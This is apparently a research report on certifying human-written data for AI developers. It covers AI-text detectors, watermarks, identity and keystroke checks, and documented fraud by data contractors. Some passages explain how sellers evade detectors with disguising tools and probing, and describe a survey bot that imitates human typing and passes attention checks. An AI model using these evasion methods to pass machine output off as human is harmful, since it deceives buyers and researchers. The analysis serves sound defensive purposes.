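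Binoculars, an open detector, corrects for this with two closely related models, A and B. It calculates A's average surprise at the actual words, then divides it by A's average surprise at the words B would predict in the same places. If the actual words average 3.0 bits and B's predictions 3.5, the score is 0.86. A person's text about the same beaver might average 4.2 bits against the same 3.5, for a score of 1.2. Binoculars flags texts that score below a chosen threshold.

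### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a model adds to text while generating it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which, for each new word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The model slightly favours green words. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. In 200 words by a person, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability that such a text would contain 140 or more green words by chance is less than one in ten million. Other schemes use the key to control the random choice of words without favouring a fixed list.

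The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Dingfelder and Riess point out that watermarking usually requires control of the text generator, which only the model's provider has. A seller can use a model that doesn't watermark its output, including one that runs on the seller's own computer, or weaken a watermark by heavily rewriting the text. Suppose half of the texts offered for sale are machine-written and 60% of those carry a watermark that the certifier can read. If the certifier rejects every watermarked text, 29% of the remaining texts are still machine-written.

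### Accuracy on whole documents

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. With each detector's cut-off set at the middle of its scale, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of machine ones. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages and missed 3% to 37% of machine ones.

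The headline figures for Pangram are even better, but they use a separate cut-off for each genre, chosen to give the best results on the same passages used for testing. The best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A certifier would have to choose cut-offs without knowing which passages were human-written.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same detectors on text from the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, and 297 machine passages for each of two kinds of prompt. When the prompt only named a topic, no detector missed more than 1% of the machine passages. When the models had to imitate a particular author from samples, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, and each detector missed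 about a quarter or more of the imitations in it.

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. In a larger check, Visokay and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. This is broadly consistent with the company's own figure of one error in 24,000 human documents, reported by The Decoder in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

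The sensitivity of Pangram 4 is less certain. The company says it catches 99.66% of AI text. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that it caught about 87% on RAID, a public collection whose machine text comes mostly from models of around 2023. But Masrour and colleagues report that the older Pangram 3.3 caught 99.07% of a sample from RAID. The two samples may have differed in the models used or the length of the texts, but a gap this large is a reason for a certifier to run its own tests.

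Accuracy drops sharply outside English. In eight other languages, Binoculars caught only 15.1% of machine text, the open version of Pangram 36.3%, and Pangram 4 70.8%. Binoculars may also do badly on ordinary English web pages. It caught 73% of the machine text in RAID, but Visokay and colleagues' statistical model, which also learns from the web pages themselves, puts the difference between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate on those pages close to zero. In the audit model, deterrence is proportional to that difference, so a check with a difference near zero would deter almost nobody.

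Combining two detectors reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The open Pangram model and Binoculars wrongly flag different English pages, so if a certifier rejects only texts that both flag, the false-positive rate falls to roughly 0.1%. But that rule caught only 58% of RAID's machine texts. Rejecting any text that either detector flags catches about 87% of them but wrongly rejects about 7% of human pages.

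### Edited and translated text

Detectors' results differ most on text that a person and a model wrote together. Among essays and scientific texts with a known share of machine-written words, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those that were more than three-quarters machine-written, while the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than one-quarter machine-written.

Even very light AI editing can cause a detector to flag a human text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had a small Llama model make "extremely minor" edits to human texts. Pangram flagged 43% of the edited texts and GPTZero flagged 65%. Both detectors have changed since, and the makers of Pangram 4 say it can distinguish light polishing from full generation. Such a flag is a mistake if the certificate allows spelling correction, but it may be correct if the certificate allows no AI use at all.

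*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram seldom returned an "AI" verdict on essays written before ChatGPT. False positives became much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts. For GPTZero, counting mixed verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. A certifier that wants to catch partly machine-written work therefore has to wrongly accuse more honest writers.

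Masrour and colleagues tested Pangram 3.3 on 600 pieces of academic writing translated by Google Translate, counting any flag as a false positive. Pangram flagged 0.17% of them. But machine translations are synthetic by this report's definitions, so a buyer of human English would have wanted all 600 flagged. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

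### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known bias is against people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven early detectors on 91 essays written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. A writer with a smaller vocabulary tends to choose common words, and a perplexity-based detector can misclassify such text as a model's.

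Newer classifiers seem to have reduced this bias greatly, but most of the evidence comes from their makers. Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the same 91 essays. This is weak evidence because the essays have been public for years, and Masrour and colleagues themselves warn that developers can easily train on public tests. In Pangram's own larger comparison, its detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of longer second-language texts. Turnitin wrongly flagged 1.4% of them, close to its 1.3% rate for native speakers.

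Detectors' accuracy also depends on the kind of writing. Of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged in Epoch AI's test, 16 were fiction. Pangram 3.3's highest reported false-positive rate was for poetry, at 0.49%, and its makers warn about lists, manuals, templates and dense equations. This matters for commissioned expert work, where a chemist's solution may be mostly formulas. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 28.5% of old web pages that mixed English with another language, perhaps partly because it reacted to site templates.

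A detection threshold that works on one collection of texts may fail on another. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human test texts, but it then flagged 4.5% of old web pages in English. In tests reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025), GLTR, an older open detector, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, while Binoculars flagged none.

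Researchers can measure false positives reliably on old writing, but not on most new writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Some of those flags may be mistakes, and others may reflect AI assistance that nobody recorded. If people start to write more like chatbots, false positives could rise, and tests on old text would not detect the change.

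### How much a clean result proves

A buyer cares about the share of accepted data that is human, which depends on how many machine-written items sellers offered. If *m* is the machine-written share of offers, *d* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, the human share of accepted items is

(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + *m*(1 − *d*)]

Suppose a buyer screens 1,000 offered items with a detector that catches 90% of machine text (*d* = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of human text (*f* = 0.01). If half the items are machine-written, the buyer accepts 495 human items and 50 machine ones, so about 91% of the accepted data is human. If 90% are machine-written, the buyer accepts 99 human items and 90 machine ones, and the human share falls to about 52%. Pangram and GPTZero achieved a sensitivity close to 0.9 when models imitated an author.

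The table shows the human share of accepted data at three levels of sensitivity, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. The lowest sensitivity is about what the open Pangram model achieved on RAID.

| Machine-written share of offers | Sensitivity 72% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 78% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 28% | 52% | 92% |

The false-positive rate hardly affects these figures. Reducing it from 1% to zero would raise the 52% by less than half a percentage point. The rate matters much more to sellers, especially where fraud is rare. If only 2% of offers are machine-written, the example detector flags 18 machine-written offers and about 10 human-written ones in every 1,000, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

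### Estimating a share and certifying a document

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how much of the web is machine-written but not accurate enough to certify individual pages. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest. It flags 1,800 machine pages and about 338 human ones, or 21.4% of the total. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them and calculate the true share of 25%. But a certificate has to be right about each page, and the correction doesn't identify the 338 human pages that were wrongly flagged or the 700 machine pages that were missed.

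Bestvater and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and the commercial Pangram 3.3 gave the same verdict on 96% of pages. Most pages were clearly human, however, which makes agreement easy. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both models flagged about the same share of pages, these figures imply that they disagreed on roughly half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

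Detection alone sometimes can't settle a dispute over a single text, because a detector's low average error rate doesn't show whether it is wrong about that text. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when they wrote.

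### When sellers are paid to pass

Correcting a web-wide estimate also requires error rates that are roughly the same on the test data and on the web. Paying sellers for text that passes a detector changes those rates. Most people who publish machine text on the web have little reason to care whether a detector flags it, but a seller of certified data loses money if it does. The seller can buy access to the same commercial detector and submit only text that passes. If every dishonest seller did this, the certifier's check would catch none of them, however sensitive the detector was in published tests.

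Some commercial tools disguise machine text. When Jabarian and Imas ran machine-written passages through one of them, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. They tested only one such tool, in 2025, and both the tools and the detectors have changed since. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend routine public audits of detectors, similar to stress tests for banks.

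A certifier could use a detector that sellers can't access. Pangram says it has internal models that catch disguised text almost perfectly, but it has not released them because they wrongly flag human writing more often. Even if the detector were secret, each rejection would give sellers some information about it, so a seller with many accounts could gradually learn what passes.

### A theoretical limit

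Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that better language models will eventually make detection unreliable. Let *V* be the largest difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate that any possible detector could achieve. Statisticians call this the total variation distance between human and machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the chance of a detector scoring a random machine text above a random human one is at most

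½ + *V* − *V*²/2

If *V* is 1, the limit is 1, so perfect detection is possible. If *V* is 0.2, the limit is 0.68, and if *V* is zero, the detector can only guess. A small *V* also makes deterrence expensive, because *d* − *f* cannot exceed *V* in any audit based on the text alone.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that longer texts or more samples can make detection possible again as long as *V* is above zero. Suppose the best test flags 60% of machine passages and 40% of human ones, so *V* is 0.2. A certifier could collect several passages from each seller and reject anyone who had more than half of them flagged. With 25 passages, this would catch about 85% of sellers who used a machine throughout and wrongly reject about 15% of honest ones. With 101 passages, it would catch about 98% and wrongly reject about 2%.

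Like any check that judges sellers on many items, this works less well when a seller fakes only some of them, or when the detector keeps mistaking an honest writer's style for a machine's. It also can't help with one short answer from a new seller.

Current models are still far from the limit in English prose. Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test put *V* at around 0.9 or higher even for imitated styles. But *V* depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a certifier can't rely on a value measured with ordinary prompts.

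### What a check costs

Jabarian and Imas calculated that the average fee per passage in 2025 was 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. Pangram 4 costs more, according to The Decoder, at 5 cents per 100 words, or 25 cents for a 500-word document. At that rate, checking an 80,000-word book would cost $40, less than 1% of the $5,000 that HarperCollins's licence brings in.

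Having people read a million 500-word web pages to check them for pretraining would cost $250,000. The open Pangram model handled about 30 pages a second in Visokay and colleagues' study. At that rate, it could check a million pages in a little over nine hours for under $30, assuming processor time costs $3 an hour.

The free detector can still cost more overall for commissioned work, because wrongly rejecting work also costs money. If a worker earns $15 for a 500-word text, the open model's 4.5% false-positive rate on old English web pages would waste about 68 cents per honest text. Pangram 4's rate of about 0.01% on old web pages would waste less than a cent, and the saving would exceed the 25-cent fee.

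## Verifying the writer and the act of writing

Suppliers can also check the people they hire and record them at work. This gives buyers some evidence even about data that detection software can't classify. But a real, fully qualified person can pass most of these checks and still copy answers from a chatbot.

### Identity and credentials

Prolific, a British company, recruits people for academic studies and AI training. Applicants must record a live video selfie, which software compares with a government identity document, according to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*. The company invites 13% of its waiting list to take this and other entry checks, and 55% of those invited pass, so about 7% of the list gets in. Members later face unannounced video checks. They have one hour to respond, and the company suspends anyone who fails, according to Prolific's *Product Updates*.

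These checks show that a person with a genuine document opened the account and could still appear on camera later. They also make dismissal a real penalty, because Prolific doesn't let banned participants rejoin.

Automated accounts seem rarer where platforms check identities. Prolific cites a 2026 preprint by Kay and Vlasceanu, who flagged almost no participants as synthetic on Prolific or its competitor CloudResearch Connect, compared with about 9% on Qualtrics. In another comparison, 16% of the data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked machine-completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Those answers were so inconsistent that they probably came from older survey scripts rather than chatbots. The platforms also differ in pay and recruitment, so identity checks may not explain the whole difference. Prolific says the most common AI problem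 in online research is now verified people using chatbots.

Suppliers of expert work also check qualifications. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White told Asplund that the company has verified its participants' credentials and skills. In *How AI training company Mercor, valued at $10B in 2025, uses AI*, Dzieza reported for The Verge and New York Magazine that Mercor applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer, and that those who accept an offer agree to a background check and install monitoring software. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries the report in Chinese.

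A credential check can keep out people who don't know chemistry, but it can't stop a chemist from having a chatbot do the work. Qualified people also have the most to gain from doing so. A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict saves about $1.29 of work, while a lawyer who has a chatbot write a memo may save an hour worth $400.

### One person, one account

A personhood credential lets people prove that they are real people without giving their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set two requirements in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link the holder's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

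To get a credential, someone shows an issuer that they are a real person, for example by appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The issuer puts the credential on the person's phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website also receives a pseudonym that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on every other site. If the site bans the pseudonym, the person can't return with a second account, although the site never learns who they are. If several organisations issue credentials, one person may be able to collect several, so the limit of one account per person depends on how well the whole system prevents this.

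A supplier that pays contractors usually needs their names, so the anonymity that personhood credentials offer is of little use to it. The credentials are better suited to a forum whose members write for free under pseudonyms and whose owner sells the text. They would stop one operator from using thousands of accounts to fill the forum with machine text, but they wouldn't stop a genuine member from posting a chatbot's answer.

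The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an iris scan from a device called an orb, and each service decides which level of verification it requires. By April 2026, about 17.9 million people had signed up, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The North American users make up well under 1% of the population there, so a data supplier that required World ID would lose nearly all its workers in the region.

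World now mainly targets businesses. It plans to charge the services that use World ID, keep it free for individuals, and reduce its presence in most of its markets, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, have objected to the scans. In October, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms were adopting the system (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). On a Zoom video call, the system uses a participant's phone camera to check them against the encrypted record from the orb, then displays a badge marking them as human.

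World Foundation, the nonprofit behind the project, distinguishes between identity (who someone is), presence (whether a live human is taking part now) and continuity (whether this is the same human as before) in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a letter to American financial regulators. The foundation also acknowledges that people can share or transfer credentials. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relayed reports of iris scans selling for as little as $30. None of these shows whether the person present produced the content, which a buyer of human data needs to know. World has released a tool that lets AI agents act on behalf of verified people, so a valid credential may accompany work that a machine did.

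### Recording the work

Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful while they work. According to Mercor, it logs working time, takes a small number of screenshots an hour and collects other signs of activity, partly to confirm that the person it hired did the work. Screenshots are a weak check on brief chatbot use. If the program takes four screenshots at random moments in an hour and a contractor has a chatbot on the screen for three minutes of it, the chance that at least one screenshot shows the chatbot is about 19%.

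Prolific offers a check for AI-assisted answers that looks for signs such as pasting and switching between browser tabs. The company reports that in testing, the check caught 78.9% of AI-assisted answers, 98.7% of its flags were correct, and 88.4% of its verdicts overall were right. These figures imply that just over half of the test answers were AI-assisted, whereas Prolific's own audits put the share among its participants below 1%.

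The 98.7% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are AI-assisted. The check would catch about 8 of them and, at the company's stated false-positive rate of 0.6%, also flag about 6 honest answers, so more than four in ten flags would be wrong. Prolific tells researchers to treat a flag as a reason to review an answer. If a researcher rejects the work anyway, the participant has to appeal to that researcher, according to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks*.

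This check is also unsuitable for much of what AI developers buy. Prolific's guidance for researchers, *What are authenticity checks?*, advises against using it for answers without free text, very short answers and tasks that require outside research. That rules out preference judgments made with a click, as well as most legal memos.

A history of drafts shows every insertion and deletion, so a reviewer can see whether an essay was pasted in all at once and whether the argument changed as the writer worked. It is less useful against someone who types out an AI-generated draft and then revises it.

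### Do typing records show who composed the text?

Keystroke records might distinguish people who compose text from people who copy it, because composers stop to think about what to write next, while copyists only have to read and type. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports that a classifier built by Zhang, Deane and Hao distinguished the two with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment, and that accuracy exceeded 90% in a later study of large-scale tests.

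Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes a measure that also uses the words. It is the rank correlation between each word's difficulty, scored for example by how unexpected the word is after those before it, and the length of the pause before it. The correlation would be 1 if a harder word always followed a longer pause, and zero if pauses had nothing to do with difficulty. Condrey puts it at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. But the two ranges come from different datasets, with different people and texts, so the task may not account for all of the difference.

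Condrey also trained a classifier on seven typing features, using essays by 4,971 writers, and tested it against pasted text and three kinds of imitated typing. The classifier scored a randomly chosen genuine session as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake one 83% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a certifier that wrongly rejects 10% of genuine sessions would catch about 53% of fakes, and one that wrongly rejects only 1% would catch about 16%.

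Those rates would be expensive for expert work. For a $400 memo, the surcharge that compensates honest lawyers for false accusations would be about $94 at the 10% setting and $26 at the 1% setting. The 1% setting also needs a much larger penalty. Even if the certifier checked every memo, a cheat would have to lose about $2,600 when caught, including the fee.

These results don't show how well the method works when someone retypes a chatbot's essay. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) compares 34 such sessions with 37 sessions of composing and finds that the variability of typing speed differed by only 0.14 standard deviations. This measure doesn't take the words into account, so it is cruder than the correlation with difficulty. Still, a certifier shouldn't assume that 95% accuracy on one copying task will carry over to another.

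### Supervised rooms

Having people write in a supervised room largely verifies who is writing and that they write the text themselves. As in an examination centre, staff check each person's identity, take away phones and provide computers that can't reach a chatbot. The supplier has to keep the task secret until workers are in the room, because a worker who saw it earlier could memorise a machine's answer. The buyer then has to trust the supervisors to enforce these rules.

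Working in a supervised room can also make the work worse. A lawyer needs case databases and a chemist may need specialised software, and some of these tools now have AI features that the supervisors would have to disable. A supplier could instead bring each expert in for an occasional day and compare that day's work with what the expert submits from home. If the supervised work were much worse, the supplier would have reason to investigate, although nerves and unfamiliar equipment could also explain the difference.

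### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signed provenance records. A camera or editing program records how a file was made and calculates a short fingerprint of its content. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single letter of the content changes the fingerprint.

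The signature proves that the holder of the key made the statement about that exact file, but not that the statement is true. A camera can sign an image as its sensor records it, although someone could still photograph a screen. A word processor can sign text as someone types it, but the signature doesn't show whether they copied it.

Text also loses its record more easily than images do. When someone copies a paragraph into another program, the attached file data usually isn't copied with it. Recent versions of the standard allow the record to be stored in the text as invisible characters, but software that cleans web pages for training may delete them. Losing the record matters less in a direct sale, because the supplier can send the signed records in a separate file. These records can help the buyer in a dispute, since a supplier that signed a false statement about a particular item can't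 later deny having made it.

### Dated archives

Showing that a text predates chatbots is the only one of these checks that can rule out their use without anyone having watched the writer. The date has to come from someone other than the seller, because a publisher can put any date on its own page. A library's printed copy can date a book, and an archived copy can date a web page if its wording matches the text being sold.

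But some old text is machine-generated too. Machine translation and automatically generated sports and financial reports were common before 2022, and some companies were already using GPT-3 to write marketing copy. A cautious buyer could set the cut-off at 2019 and lose only a few years of text.

This supply can grow only if people find or digitise old material that isn't yet online. It doesn't discuss later laws, discoveries or events, and it is unsuitable for secret tests because developers have already trained on much of it. An archive can still date new text for future use. If text is reliably dated to 2026, the models of 2030 can't have written it, though an earlier model may have.

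### Which goods can bear which check

Suppliers rarely publish what these checks cost, so the table relies on the following assumptions. An identity check costs $2 per applicant, 55% of applicants pass, and a rater stays for 500 labels. Monitoring software costs $10 a month, spread over 126 paid hours, and a $15-an-hour reviewer spends one minute on each recorded hour. A supervised seat costs $25 an hour. A label takes five minutes, and a book takes 160 hours at 500 words an hour. The percentages leave out the cost of false accusations.

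| Check | $1.30 label | $400 expert hour | $5,000 book licence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Whether the person did the work |
| Recorded screen and typing | 2% | 0.1%, or 8% if another lawyer spends five minutes on the review | 1% | Whether the person copied |
| Supervised room | 160% | 6%, or 19% with an hour's paid travel per eight-hour day | 80% | Whether the supervisors are honest |
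| Signed record | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Whether the signed statement is true |
| Archive date | Not possible for new work | Not possible for new work | Under 0.1% for an old book | Very little, if the date is early enough |

The price of a $1.30 label can cover an identity check and some monitoring, but neither shows that the judgment is the rater's own. Some labelling companies already have their workers in offices. If supervision there costs $5 an hour per desk, it adds 42 cents to each label, about a third of its price. A buyer might pay that for a few thousand important judgments, but probably not for a million routine ones.

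Expert work is valuable enough to justify nearly every check, including having experts write in a supervised room. The main obstacle is that people who earn $400 an hour may not agree to work there.

An old book's date is enough to show that a person wrote it. For a new book, recording the writing process would cost about 1% of one licence fee, but the author would have to start recording before writing the first chapter. Supervising the writing would cost about 80% of one fee, or 8% of the total if ten developers licensed the book at the same price.

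### What monitoring costs the workers

The table also leaves out what workers lose. At Mercor, Insightful records working time to the second, and contractors can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive, according to 凤凰网. If they don't type for a few minutes, they get a prompt to confirm that they are still working. A supplier that penalises pauses discourages the long ones that distinguish composing from copying, which weakens its evidence that workers wrote the text themselves.

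To appear faster, one writer turned the program off while reading instructions and worked unpaid after passing the time limit. A retail specialist whose limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half turned it off and asked chatbots for help. Both left gaps in the record, but only the specialist cheated. The supplier might have prevented both gaps by allowing more time.

People who dislike being watched may also demand higher pay. If lawyers wanted 5% more to accept monitoring, the increase would be $20 an hour, about 60 times the cost of the software and basic review. For a $1.30 label, a 5% increase would be 6.5 cents, more than twice the cost of monitoring it.

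Storing verification records is also dangerous, partly because workers can't change a stolen face scan as they could a password. Mercor confirmed a security breach in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, summarises a complaint that alleges attackers took about four terabytes of data, including facial biometrics, background checks and screenshots of contractors' computers. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Some plaintiffs also object to the monitoring itself and say that Mercor shared the results with clients.

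Employers may also keep such recordings for their value as AI training data. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes the shortage of this data as a stronger incentive for workplace monitoring than saving money on managers. A model can learn how an expert does a job from a recording of the work, so a buyer might pay for the recording itself. That could cover the cost of verification, but workers would then be handing over more than the answers they agreed to sell.

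McGurk and Khachaturov argue that verification should be portable, private, and designed to protect workers' bargaining power. A contractor who could take a verified work history to another supplier wouldn't have to repeat every check and could more easily refuse bad terms. But the history would have to reveal little about past projects, since the labs keep those secret.

Some honest people can't pass the checks. Identity checks exclude people without accepted documents. Condrey warns that typing tests may misjudge people who write in a second language, have a motor impairment or use a screen reader, and that people who dictate leave no keystrokes to analyse. Thresholds set on English may also fail for Arabic or Japanese. Prolific advises researchers not to run its check for automated participants in studies that require accessibility tools. A supplier that applies all these checks will tend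 to end up with fluent typists who write in English at a desktop computer, so its data will lose some of the variety that makes human text worth buying.

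## How sellers pass off machine text as human

Label fraud is well documented in low-paid online work, but apparently nobody has published a rate of such fraud in the expert work and preference judgments that AI developers buy. The best evidence from the developers' own projects is a case that became public in September 2026.

### The contractors on OpenAI projects

OpenAI relies on outside contractors to improve ChatGPT's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), written for the news site 404 Media, described one project in which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations, summarise what each user wanted, then rate and critique several possible answers. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having AI do their work.

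The firmest details come from internal documents that 404 Media obtained. According to one, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Another forbids contractors who review other contractors' work to use GPTZero or any other detector, on the grounds that detectors "are not reliable". These reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers must not tell workers why they suspect AI, because workers who know the signs can hide them more easily. The signs include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work.

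The reports of dismissals come mostly from anonymous sources. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said people had lost work for using AI. One described "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, which is too vague to estimate a rate. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

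Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company said its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes experts when it confirms they have done so. It did not say how many it had removed. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs.

The ban on detectors seems too strict for long texts, but a short critique contains little text for a detector to analyze, and a rating contains none. Keeping the reasons for suspicion secret is also a problem for honest contractors who write like chatbots, because they can't answer the accusation.

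A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. Nobody else confirmed this account, but simple arithmetic supports the contractor's doubt. If raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and one rater in a hundred reverses every choice, overall accuracy falls only to 79.4%.

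### How often paid workers use chatbots

The first widely cited estimate of how many crowd workers use language models is now mainly of historical interest. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to write summaries. They estimated from typing records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the figure might not apply to tasks less suited to chatbots.

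*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) compared suspected chatbot use among survey participants on Prolific and MTurk. In July and August 2025, the researchers paid people on both platforms $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, or $15 an hour. They suspected participants of using a chatbot if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

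Each group had only about 50 people, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The MTurk figure may include people who ticked "yes" at random when asked about AI. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts.

A study that Prolific funded in 2026 found far less. According to Retraction Watch, its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, though it flagged about 16% on MTurk. In a trial, the tool had caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But Prolific has a financial interest in the result, outside researchers can't test the tool, and the study recruited people with high approval ratings. The low rate mainly concerns software that completes whole surveys, and is weaker evidence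 about verified people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a higher figure for Prolific, where 34% of participants in a 2024 sample said they used AI to answer open-ended questions. That survey asked about people's habits, whereas Xu and Malkin looked for AI use in one short survey.

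| Source | Platform and date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, 2023 | Typing records and a classifier suggest AI use | 33–46% |
| Survey cited by Westwood | Prolific, 2024 | People say they use AI for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Suspicious pasting, or an admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 2025 | Suspicious pasting, or an admission | 84% |
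| Prolific's study, reported by Retraction Watch | 12 companies, 2026 | Software probably completed the survey | Under 1% |
| Prolific's study, reported by Retraction Watch | MTurk, 2026 | Software probably completed the survey | About 16% |

Chatbot answers can change what a buyer learns. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, 30% of ordinary answers included a request to delete it, compared with 11% of suspected AI answers. A company relying on the suspected AI answers would have underestimated the demand for deletion. Those answers also covered more topics and were more alike.

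Buyers often fail to notice AI use or to punish it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers they attributed to a language model. Of these, 17 rejected such work, 17 blocked the workers, and 13 took no action against them. Six kept the answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer the survey.

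Very fast work may be a poor warning sign of AI use, though many of these researchers, like OpenAI's reviewers, treated it as one. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes versus 6), although the difference could be due to chance. Human judgment did better. Of the participants whose answers struck human readers as machine-written, 80% had also pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI.

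### Automated respondents

A cheat can also have software complete an entire survey. Westwood built a program that reads each question, answers as an invented person, and remembers its earlier answers. It can imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It also declined 98% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution exactly.

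Westwood put the cost at about 5 cents per completed survey. If the survey pays $1.50, the cheat keeps $1.45.

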